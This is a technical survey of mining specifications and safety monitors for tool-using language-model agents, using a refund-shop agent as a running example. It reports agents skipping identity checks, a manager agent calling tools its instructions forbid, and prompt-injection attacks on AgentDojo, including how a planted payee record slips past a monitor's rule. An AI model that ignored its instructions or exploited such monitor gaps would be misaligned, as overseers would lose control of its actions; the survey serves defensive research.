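Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that looks for regularities in the values of a program's variables. They call all of these invariants, including the ones that hold only when a procedure starts or ends, which are preconditions and postconditions. Daikon has a menu of 75 templates, such as "*x* is never zero", "*x* ≤ *y*" and "*y* = *ax* + *b*". In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

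1. Add instructions to the program that record its variables whenever a procedure starts or ends.
2. Fill in each template with every suitable combination of variables, and treat all the resulting candidates as true.
3. Go through the recorded values and discard a candidate as soon as one set of values contradicts it.
4. Report the candidates that survive.

Suppose the shop's refund tool runs four times, and Daikon records these invented values each time the tool finishes.

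| Refund | Customer paid | Refunded | Left to refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | $38 | $0 |
| 2 | $90 | $40 | $50 |
| 3 | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| 4 | $184 | $100 | $84 |

After the first refund, "refunded = paid" and "left to refund = 0" are both still possible. The second refund rules out both. "Left to refund = paid − refunded" holds for all four and is a real rule. "The amount refunded is an even number" also holds for all four but is spurious.

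To guard against such coincidences, Daikon estimates how likely a pattern would be to appear by chance, and reports it only if that probability is below a threshold the user sets. If odd and even amounts are equally common, the probability of four even amounts in a row is about 6%, so a threshold of 1% would exclude this candidate. But if the shop happens to price everything in even dollars, the pattern will hold for thousands of refunds and pass any such test.

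One of Daikon's real outputs contains a similar error. Ernst and colleagues ran it on a small Java class that stores items in a stack, and it reported that no item on the stack is ever null, Java's marker for "nothing here". The class doesn't require this, but the tests had never put a null on the stack. They still find the report useful because it shows the programmer which test is missing. Likewise, "every refund is under $200" could prompt the shop's owner to try returning a $450 coffee machine.

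On Java programs, an automatic checker could prove more than 95% of the properties that Daikon reported. A proven property holds every time the program runs, but the programmer may never have intended it.

### Whether people can spot the wrong rules

Someone has to remove the spurious invariants. An earlier study found this usually easy, but its participants had a program checker. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested people without one. Thirty students at two South Korean universities each received a printout of one of three Java classes, with between 84 and 127 invariants from Daikon, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. The researchers had already tried to disprove every invariant with 100,000 random tests, a further 24 hours of testing and their own reading of the code.

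Depending on the class and the university, the students on average misjudged 9% to 32% of the correct invariants and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. The 59% came from students at one university judging the stack class, for which Daikon had produced 55 correct and 30 incorrect invariants. At those students' average error rates, a reviewer would discard about 14 correct invariants and keep 41 correct and 18 incorrect ones. The share of incorrect invariants would fall only from 35% to 30%.

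These were students working on paper with unfamiliar code, so a shop owner who knows the business may do better. But the students had a simpler question to answer, because they could assume that the program was correct and had to decide only whether each invariant always held. A person reviewing mined clauses for an agent must also decide whether the agent ought to behave that way. Staats and colleagues found no strong link between the students' errors and their grades, their experience or the complexity of the code.

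### Learning a state machine from related calls

Daikon's templates compare values at one point in a program, so they don't capture rules about the order of events. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) introduced a method for finding such rules and called it specification mining. They assumed that a working program mostly uses an interface correctly, even if it has bugs, so common behaviour is probably correct.

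Long traces mix unrelated events. If the refund agent handles two customers at once, its trace might read "look up 114, look up 141, refund 141, refund 114". The method separates such strands before it learns anything:

1. **Record** each call to the interface, with its arguments and results.
2. **Link** each call that creates or changes an object to the later calls that use it. An expert first lists which arguments do which, once for each interface.
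3. **Extract** small groups of linked calls around a chosen kind of call, such as a refund. Software then replaces the particular values with neutral names, so orders 114 and 141 both become *x*, and both groups read "look up *x*, refund *x*".
4. **Learn** an automaton from these groups. The algorithm merges states that tend to lead to the same next few calls, which lets it represent loops, and notes how often each transition occurs.
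5. **Trim** the transitions that a run is unlikely to take, and have a person inspect what is left.
6. **Check** other traces against the result and investigate the ones that don't fit.

The third step keeps a lookup of one order from justifying a refund on another.

Ammons and colleagues tried the method on programs for X11, the windowing system used on Unix computers. They chose a copy-and-paste rule from its manual: when a program claims ownership of the selected text, it must pass on the timestamp of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. One of the researchers recorded a trace of each program by using it for a few minutes.

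The miner could not find the rule from all the traces at once because several of the programs broke it. So the researchers started with one program and added the others in random order. Whenever a trace failed the current rule, an expert decided whether to widen the rule or reject the trace. The researchers list 17 programs and give results for 16, the first of which was the starting point.

| Result for the other 15 programs | Number |
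|---|---|
| Passed | 4 |
| Failed because the mined rule was still too strict | 6 |
| Failed because of a harmless departure from the manual's rule | 3 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |

The final automaton has six states and closely matches the manual. The method found two bugs. The three harmless departures came from programs that used the selection mechanism to send their own messages, which the rule was never meant to cover, and they revealed a gap in the manual.

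Still, only two of the 11 failures were bugs. Five of the 16 programs broke the published rule, so the assumption that common behaviour is correct barely held. An expert also did the trimming because there were too few traces to do it automatically. The experiment therefore supports combining mining with human judgement more than it supports mining alone.

### Giving more weight to better code

If bad examples spoil a miner's results, giving more weight to good ones could help. *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) compares earlier miners to someone who learns English grammar from school essays without checking which ones passed. Its miner looks for rules of the form "*b* must follow *a*", such as "close every file you open". The traces are possible paths through the source code, up to 20 for each method, rather than recordings of the program running.

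The miner scores each path on measures that might indicate how far to trust it: how often the program is likely to take the path, whether programmers copied the code from elsewhere, how recently and how often they changed it, how readable it is, how many paths the method contains, whether the path can occur at all, and how much of the project the code's last author wrote. Le Goues and Weimer then used linear regression on rules they already knew to be valid or invalid to learn how much weight to give each score.

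Expected frequency was the most informative score, followed by copying. The author's share of the project made no significant difference.

One experiment compared two versions of a rule miner with two earlier miners, ECC and WN, on seven Java programs with 866,000 lines of code. The "normal" version balances finding rules against avoiding false ones, which are patterns that the programmers never needed to follow. The "precise" version only tries to avoid false rules.

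| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | Share of rules that were false | Violations found with the valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| WN | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Normal | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Precise | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The drop in the share of false rules from 89% to 5% is impressive, but the precise miner found fewer than a third as many valid rules as WN. In an agent's contract, any of the missed rules could be an identity check. The 5% is one false rule out of 21, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Le Goues and Weimer judged the rules themselves and rechecked only a sample of their verdicts.

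A second experiment tested the choice of traces separately by varying the input to an unchanged WN miner. With all the feasible paths, the miner found 75 valid rules. It also found 75 with the most trustworthy 60% of the paths, but 56 with a random 60% and two with the least trustworthy quarter. Even with the most trustworthy quarter, however, 89% of the rules it found were false.

### From "never observed" to "not allowed"

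A false rule in a list of suggestions wastes a reviewer's time. Security researchers have gone further and treated any behaviour outside the recorded pattern as a reason to raise an alarm or block the program.

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) builds a profile of a program's normal behaviour from its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. The method slides a window along a normal trace and records which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then counts the pairs in a new trace that are missing from the profile.

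The same method would work on tool calls. With a window of three, the run "look up order, check identity, refund, confirm" adds five pairs to the profile, such as "refund comes one step after check identity". A new run of "look up order, refund, confirm" contains three pairs. Two are missing from the profile, because the refund and the confirmation each come one step sooner after the lookup than in the earlier run. The method would therefore flag the skipped identity check even if nobody had written a rule requiring it. But if the profile also included the shop's three runs without a check, the shortcut would count as normal.

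Forrest and colleagues built a profile of the mail program sendmail from 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but only about 1,500 distinct pairs of calls with a window of six. Traces of other common programs differed from this profile in 5% to 32% of their pairs. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program.

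In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), normal sendmail runs of up to 1.5 million system calls produced almost no mismatches with the profile. This result doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for everyday mail, because the messages were artificial and the researchers added any mismatch to the profile as they built it. They acknowledge that nobody is likely to record every normal variation in practice.

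They also distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, and want the profile to leave out some behaviour that is legal but unusual. For example, a program that runs out of disk space may legally follow an unusual path, and an administrator would want to know about it. Leaving such paths out makes sense if the profile only raises an alarm. If it blocked calls instead, it would stop the program from handling the full disk. It would likewise stop a refund agent from handing a case to staff the first time the order database timed out.

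Sandbox mining tries to reduce such mistakes by observing more before enforcing anything. Jamrozik (2018) developed BOXMATE, which does this for Android apps. A test generator presses the app's buttons and fills in its fields while BOXMATE records which sensitive resources the app uses, such as the camera or the user's location. In later use, the sandbox blocks access to any other sensitive resource or asks the user to confirm it. Building a sandbox takes less than an hour, and frequently used functions need few or no confirmations.

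In a trial on 12 popular apps, the set of sensitive functions soon stopped growing, and a check of 18 typical uses produced few false alarms. None of those apps was malicious, so the trial could not measure how many attacks the sandbox would miss. A later system, which compares the details of each access more flexibly, was tested on 25 pairs of apps, each a benign app and a copy with malicious code added. It caught 80% of the malicious behaviour, and 17% of its alarms were false.

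Generated tests can't cover everything. If a banking app uses the camera only to deposit a cheque, and the generator has no account to log in with, the sandbox will treat the camera as forbidden. The approach also depends on the app behaving well during the tests, because the sandbox will later permit anything the app did in them.

### Mining rules in temporal logic

The rule "*b* must follow *a*" is one of the simplest in temporal logic, where it reads "always, if *a*, then eventually *b*". Even this form is difficult to mine at scale. According to Le Goues and Weimer, Gabel and Su proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The number of results is also a problem. Gabel and Su's miner produced more than 13,000 candidate rules from one of the seven Java programs, while the precise miner produced six from the same program.

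Longer rules make both problems worse. If an agent has 40 tools, there are 1,560 ways to fill in a template with two different tools, and 59,280 ways to fill in one with three, such as "between *a* and *c* there must be a *b*".

A miner that isn't tied to a template can choose from even more formulas. Gold's result suggests that positive examples alone can't show which formulas are too loose, so the miner needs another criterion, such as favouring short formulas that rule out a lot.

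As of 2026, temporal logic seems better established for enforcing agents' rules than for finding them. ContrAgent, for instance, takes most of its formulas from written policies, and Xiao and colleagues tested its few mined clauses only on the attacks they were mined from.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Like the calls in these experiments, tool calls have names, arguments and results. Daikon's templates could therefore test the amount of a refund, and the method of Ammons and colleagues could follow one order through a busy trace. A team could also give more weight to some runs, such as those a staff member has reviewed. Experiments would be needed to find out which signs of quality matter for agents, since the score for authorship proved useless here.

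Variation between runs causes more difficulty. Sendmail's profile stopped growing because the program takes the same path in the same circumstances. An agent can take a new route through a task it has done a hundred times, so its profile may keep growing and raising false alarms. Strict miners such as Daikon instead lose real rules. If an agent skips the identity check in 2% of its runs, the rule has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 runs (0.98¹⁰⁰). Tolerating exceptions would save the rule but could also keep harmless habits, as with the shop's 20 refunds.

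Profiles also go out of date. Forrest and colleagues built each profile for a particular version and configuration of a program. Changing an agent's model or rewording its prompt creates a new version, so the agent's team would have to record its behaviour again.

Generated tests are easier to adapt. Before enforcing a mined clause, the shop could have a language model play customers with expensive returns, gift cards and missing orders, while the agent uses copies of its tools that move no money. This should expose many false rules before they block a real customer. But a simulated fraudster may talk the agent into a bad refund, and a miner that permits whatever it observes would then permit such refunds. Someone has to judge whether the agent acted correctly in the new runs before they are used to widen the contract.

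Nothing in these experiments closely resembles free text. Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of system calls, and Daikon's templates mostly compare numbers, references and lists. Suppose the refund agent sends one customer "We have refunded your $38" and another "We have refunded your $38 and will send you a new kettle". Both messages use the same tool at the same point in the trace, but only the second commits the shop to sending a kettle. To detect that commitment, a contract needs a predicate such as "the message promises something other than the refund", and probably another language model to evaluate it. A miner could then count how often the predicate is true, but someone would first have to think of looking for promises.

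## Experiments on agent traces without safety labels

Choosing what to look for is just as important when the traces come from language-model agents. Since 2025, several research teams have learned models of behaviour from such traces without labels that mark individual actions as allowed or forbidden. Some of their datasets record whether each run completed its task, but this doesn't establish whether the run was safe, because an agent can break a rule while completing its task or fail without harming anyone.

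### Building one automaton from many runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn a whole collection of traces into a single finite automaton. Their method has four steps:

1. **Label the messages.** Software gives each message a short label, called an activity. For a tool call, this is usually the tool's name. For other messages, it can be the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user: text". Amounts, order numbers and wording disappear.
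2. **Build a prefix tree.** The tree has a separate state for every distinct opening of a trace, so two runs share a path until they first differ.
3. **Merge by last activity.** All the states that the same activity leads into become one state.
4. **Drop rare transitions.** The software deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of a state.

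In the paper's example, a coding agent's trace is "user, search, edit, search, execute". Its prefix tree is a chain of six states, one for the start and one for each message. Two of these are search states, one after the user's message and one after the edit. Merging them leaves five states and creates a loop from search to edit and back.

If several runs follow this path, the last step deletes nothing. The automaton then accepts a run in which the agent searches and edits ten times before executing, which is a sensible generalisation. It also accepts "user, search, execute", in which the agent never edits anything.

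Because the automaton keeps track of only the latest activity, it is in effect a list of which activities can directly follow which. It resembles Forrest and colleagues' profiles of system calls, but with the shortest possible window. Gold's theorem rules out recovering the full set of sequences the agent could produce, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they don't do so.

### What a near-perfect fit means

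Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets. The last column of the table shows how well they could predict which runs would fail, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Task | Traces | States | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.80 |
| SWE-smith | Coding (synthetic) | 500 | 10 | 0.70 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.90 |
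| Mind2Web | Web browsing | 500 | 8 | – |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.89 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.77 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | – |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.86 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.78 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.94 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.89 |
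| Who&When | Several agents working together | 184 | 9 | – |

Replay fitness is the average share of a trace's steps that the automaton permits. On held-out data, it was at least 0.997 for every dataset. The automata capture some of the order of steps, since they rejected at least 99.9% of the sequences made by shuffling real traces.

We can learn little about the agents from the small number of states, because it always equals the number of labels plus one. SWE-agent's automaton has 25 states partly because the researchers grouped 175 commands into seven categories. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the automaton "provably minimal", but the full paper proves only that it has one state per label plus a starting state.

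The τ²-bench datasets contain runs by four language models on the same tasks. For each dataset, a single automaton learned from all four models' traces had a fitness of 1.000 on every model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of an agent's actions more than the model does. When they built an automaton from one model's traces and replayed another's, average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. Fitness was still high, but a contract that blocked every unfamiliar transition would interrupt some acceptable runs after a change of model.

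The choice of labels also makes a good fit easier. In the retail traces, every tool result gets the label "tool: text", so once a result arrives, the automaton no longer distinguishes an order lookup from any other call.

### Why the automaton can't serve as a contract

With the same labels, a correct run of the refund agent would be "customer message, lookup, result, identity check, result, refund, result". This gives the automaton a transition from "result" to "refund". It will therefore accept "customer message, lookup, result, refund", which skips the identity check, even if every run it learned from included that check.

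Giving each tool's results their own label would help, but it would not be enough. In 15 of the shop's 20 refunds, the agent looks up the order and then checks identity. In two others it checks identity first, so the refund comes straight after the lookup. Merging these 17 acceptable runs by last activity produces an automaton that also allows a run to start with a lookup and go straight to the refund, with no identity check. To enforce the identity rule, the automaton's states must record whether a check has happened, and merging by last activity discards that information.

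In a related test, Cho and colleagues deleted single messages from real traces. The automaton rejected 80% of the altered traces for retail, 77% for airline and 61% for telecom. A real shortcut would probably be harder to detect, because an agent that skips a call also skips its result, whereas deleting only the call leaves a result with no call before it.

The method also learns from failed runs as readily as from successful ones. About 84% of the SWE-agent runs and 87% of the WebArena runs failed. For SWE-agent, an automaton built from only the successful runs has 16 transitions, while one built from only the failures has 60. Dropping rare transitions doesn't remove the mistakes, because a shortcut that occurs three times is kept, while a single correct handoff to staff may be lost. Since the automaton only describes what agents have done, someone else must decide what they are authorised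 to do.

### Predicting failure

Replay fitness doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. On τ²-bench, the two groups produce identical automata. Cho and colleagues measure how well a method predicts failure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness alone has an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level.

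They therefore trained a classifier on runs labelled with their outcomes, using details such as how often a run visits each state, how many errors occur there and how unusual the transitions are. Its scores in the table include 0.89 on ATBench, where the labels mark runs as safe or unsafe. On SWE-agent it scored 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simple statistics about the trace. In a separate comparison with a fuller set of statistics, the automaton's lead was smaller (0.813 to 0.793).

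A feature that predicts failure is not necessarily something to forbid. In SWE-agent, long messages in the editing state predict failure, but banning them would not improve the agent's code.

Cho and colleagues also wrote a monitor for SWE-agent that flags runs for looping. On average it fires 32% of the way through a run. It catches 95.5% of failing runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flags fail. But 84.3% of all runs fail, so flagging every run would catch every failure and be right almost as often. Flagging every run would also score slightly higher on F1, which combines the two measures (0.914 against 0.904).

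### How many traces the automaton needs

Suppose the complete automaton has *r* transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of traces. The chance that a particular transition is missing from *N* independent traces is at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is no more than e^(−*Np*). The chance that at least one of the *r* transitions is missing is therefore at most *r*e^(−*Np*). To keep this below *δ*, the team needs

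*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*)

SWE-agent has 51 transitions. With *p* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 traces. If the rarest transition appears in one trace in a thousand, the team needs about 6,930.

The formula guarantees only that each transition appears once, but the method then deletes most transitions that appear only once. Requiring each transition to appear in two traces raises the first figure to about 920.

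Fitness becomes high well before coverage is complete. On SWE-agent, it reached 0.99 after 240 traces, but new rare commands kept appearing until about 1,200. A monitor that blocked anything unfamiliar could therefore seem ready after 240 traces but still block commands the agent needs.

### When the usual behaviour is the violation

Process mining reconstructs a flow diagram from a log of events, and businesses use it to study how their staff handle orders or claims. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied it to a toy calculator made of three agents. One agent breaks a formula into steps, another calculates, and a manager delegates the work. The manager's instructions forbid it to call tools itself.

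The researchers ran the program 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools directly, so a miner that kept common patterns would have learned this as normal behaviour for managers.

To separate intended branches from accidental ones, Fournier and colleagues used a language model to compare the diagram with the program's written instructions. At one branch, either the calculator or the manager performed the addition that follows a division. The language model matched this branch to an instruction about the order of operations, which explained why addition came next but not why the manager sometimes did it. The researchers concluded that the developer should give the manager an explicitly empty list of tools.

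Discovery was useful here because the developer had already written the rule into the prompt but might not have thought to enforce it until the traces showed the manager ignoring it. But it took the written instruction to recognise the common behaviour as a mistake. Fournier and colleagues tested only one formula, so their study illustrates the method without showing how often it works.

### Learning what a tool needs and changes

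Traces are better evidence for clauses that describe how a tool works. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers a contract for each tool, covering the tool's preconditions, effects (what a call makes true), risk and, optionally, cost.

A language model drafts the contract from the tool's name, description, input and output format, documentation and traces. Each trace records the state of the task before and after a call, and the difference shows what the call produced. Software then translates the draft into a fixed vocabulary of states and rejects anything outside it.

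In one example, the documentation suggests that a calendar search returns a list of events, but the tool for updating an event needs a specific event's identifier. A contract drafted from the documentation lists only "events" as the result, so it doesn't connect the search to the update. The traces show that an identifier becomes available after the search.

Babu and Iyer built 100 synthetic tools with hand-written contracts and compared the inferred contracts with the hand-written ones. The table shows results averaged over several language models, with one kind of evidence added at a time. For preconditions and effects, it gives F1, a score that falls when a contract omits correct items or includes wrong ones.

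| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Correct risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Also input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Also documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

The models could identify preconditions from documentation alone, but they identified effects less accurately as they read more of it. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects.

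A filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next. With contracts that Opus 4.8 drafted from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps with known answers. It did so in every step when the contracts were drafted from traces, with or without documentation. Babu and Iyer then gave agents 102 tasks involving calendars, emails and files.

| What the agent sees at each step | Tasks completed | Average tokens per task |
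|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five tools chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Tools whose preconditions hold | 62.0% | 4,648 |
| One tool, from hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| One tool, from learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

These are averages over four models. Babu and Iyer left out Llama 3.3 70B because it failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts. The one-point difference comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate fell from 96% to 92%.

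The learned contracts are impressive, but the traces came mainly from successful reference runs, in which somebody had already worked out the right sequence of tools. Babu and Iyer don't report holding out any tasks, so the contracts may have been tested on the same sequences they were learned from. Real traces would contain errors and abandoned attempts, and might never show a rare effect.

Technical preconditions can also differ from the ones an owner wants. The shop's refund tool may work without an identity check, so a contract inferred from how the tool behaves could omit the check. The filter would then hide the identity tool as unnecessary, and even a careful agent could not use it.

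The risk labels are the weakest part. Their average accuracy never exceeded 67%, and a change of state does not show how much harm it might do. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review these labels, because risk depends on permissions, the user's intentions and company policy.

### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, uses traces to predict whether a run will go wrong. A domain expert first chooses predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The software counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and builds a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

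In one example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next state. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. The expert must also define which states are unsafe, such as leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes.

While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. For instance, when the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability is 0.86, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

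The counts from the shop's 20 refunds can be used to estimate the chance of an unsafe one. Suppose the owner defines a refund without an identity check as unsafe. In the 18 refunds where the agent looks up the order first, it then checks identity 15 times and goes straight to the refund three times. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that an unseen event doesn't get a probability of zero. The chance of an unsafe refund after an order lookup is then (3 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 20%.

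With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would warn the agent after all 18 of these lookups, although only three led to a bad refund. That may be acceptable for a reminder but not for a monitor that halts the run. An ordinary clause that blocks a refund until the agent has checked identity would stop the three bad refunds and no others. Prediction is more valuable when a check just before the violation would come too late, as when a car can no longer brake in time.

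Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving with Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. The table shows how far in advance, on average, the monitor warned of each violation. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Rule in each scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
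| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Avoid collisions | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Avoid collisions | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

The loosest threshold raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Each Markov chain came from only 30 traces, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge is well below the sample size they derive for guaranteeing accurate probabilities.

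The household agent used GPT-4o-mini. Adding warnings to its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks than with warnings. These reductions are useful, but they include only behaviour that the expert's definition covers.

### Rules that the log can't support

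A monitor also depends on what its traces record. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules and applied them to traces from existing security benchmarks. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

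The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. They flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, which combine harmless-looking calls into harmful sequences.

The false alarms occur because an AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. None of the 6,899 runs Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an approval, so the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer, including legitimate payments as well as thefts.

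They then looked at τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask customers before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the customer gives explicit permission before the agent makes a change. A miner could find evidence for an approval rule in these runs. AgentDojo has many legitimate transfers and no approvals, so the rules mined from it would allow transfers without approval.

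The AgentDojo banking tasks show which rules become possible as the log records more.

| What the log records | Rule it supports | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of action | No transfers without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | Pay only recipients found in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also which lookup supplied the recipient's details | The same rule, protected against planted records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
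| Also approvals | Each payment needs its own approval | Can't be tested | Can't be tested |
| Also times and changes of state | Approvals expire | Can't be tested | Can't be tested |

The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but recording the recipient also reduces false alarms in pooled results from many models.

The second and third rows are identical because these runs contain no attack on the monitor itself. When Kekatos and colleagues added a line that made the attacker's account look like an existing payee, the simpler rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. A rule that accepted only details from a lookup the agent had made missed none. The original traces would give a miner no basis for choosing the safer rule.

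Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, any approval, the source of the information and the state before and after. A team that wants to discover clauses has to decide which fields to record before it collects traces, because it can't go back and ask what a customer would have approved.

### What people must supply first

All four of these methods need a human decision before they can use a trace.

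| Method | What people supply first | What the traces add |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | An activity label for each kind of message | Which activities directly follow which |
| Babu and Iyer | A vocabulary of states | What changes when a tool runs |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Predicates and a definition of "unsafe" | How often one state follows another |
| Kekatos and colleagues | The rules and a way to classify tools | Which runs break the rules |

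Mistakes in these choices can be hard to notice. Kekatos and colleagues classify tools by looking for words in their names. At first they counted "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but it also matched "Slack", so calls to unrelated tools for that messaging service counted as approvals. Correcting this and a related error raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

A good fit doesn't rule out bad labels either. When Cho and colleagues labelled SWE-agent's messages only by the sender's role, which left two labels, replay fitness was still 1.000, because an automaton that tracks only whose turn it is fits almost any conversation.

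They also tested ProbGuard's method without an expert's predicates, using the activity labels as states and treating the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe. The method's average AUROC for predicting failure on five datasets was 0.64, against 0.82 for their own classifier. ProbGuard was not designed for this task, so the result mainly shows how much it relies on well-chosen predicates. AutoSpec, which learns from labelled mistakes, also starts from a library of predicates.

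Better labels could make up for some of the automaton's short memory. If the shop labelled "refund after identity check" and "refund without identity check" as different activities, the three bad refunds would appear as a separate path that the owner could spot at once. But the shop would already have to suspect that identity checks matter to choose those labels.

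## Experiments that correct rules from labelled mistakes and incidents

Labels can supply some of the information that the shop's owner would otherwise have to guess. If someone marks runs 18 to 20 as bad refunds, an algorithm can search for what those three runs share and the other 17 lack. This helps so much because, as Gold's work explains, a trace marked as forbidden can expose a clause that is too loose, while permitted traces cannot.

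### How AutoSpec repairs a rule

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use labels to correct rules that experts have written. They argue that such rules go out of date whenever a team changes the agent's model, tools or prompt. Their system, AutoSpec, needs the existing rules, traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of predicates, which test such things as whether a command deletes files or whether a robot is near a stove. A rule combines predicates, and a trace counts as unsafe if any rule is true of any event in it.

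AutoSpec then repeats four steps:

1. **Find the mistakes.** It applies the rules to every labelled trace and collects the false alarms and the missed violations.
2. **Find predicates that separate them.** It looks for tests that are true of the missed violations and false of the false alarms.
3. **Generate edits.** It uses those predicates to produce many altered versions of the rules.
4. **Keep the best.** It scores each version on all the labelled traces and adopts the best one if it beats the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

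AutoSpec uses a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one program proposes a solution, another looks for a case that the solution gets wrong, and the next proposal must handle that case. Angluin's equivalence queries work similarly, except that a teacher supplies the counterexample. AutoSpec gets its counterexamples only from labelled traces, so it can't correct a mistake that nobody has labelled.

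The second step uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. The solver receives facts such as "event 3 of trace 12 reads a password file", with the missed violations as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones. It searches for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of every positive example and no negative one. Its answer has the form "(*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*)", where the predicates inside each pair of brackets must hold on the same event. AutoSpec uses the predicates in this answer as suggestions for edits, because trying every combination of predicates would take too long. It doesn't adopt the answer itself as a rule.

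### Four edits and a worked example

AutoSpec has four ways to change a rule. The examples in the table apply them to the refund shop.

| Edit | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition (AddConjunct) | The rule flags less. | "Flag refunds" becomes "flag refunds over $200". |
| Add an exception (AddException) | The rule flags less. | "Flag refunds over $200" becomes "flag refunds over $200 unless staff approved them". |
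| Add a separate rule (AddDisjunct) | The rule set flags more. | The shop also flags refunds without an identity check. |
| Drop a condition or exception (Relax) | The rule flags more. | "Flag refunds over $200 unless staff approved them" becomes "flag refunds over $200". |

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with a coding agent and 25 labelled scripts, 10 unsafe and 15 safe. The starting rule flags every network call.

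In the first iteration, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms, all on safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The predicate "is a package manager" distinguishes these scripts, so AutoSpec changes the rule to "flag network calls unless a package manager makes them". This raises precision, the share of flagged scripts that are unsafe, to 0.75.

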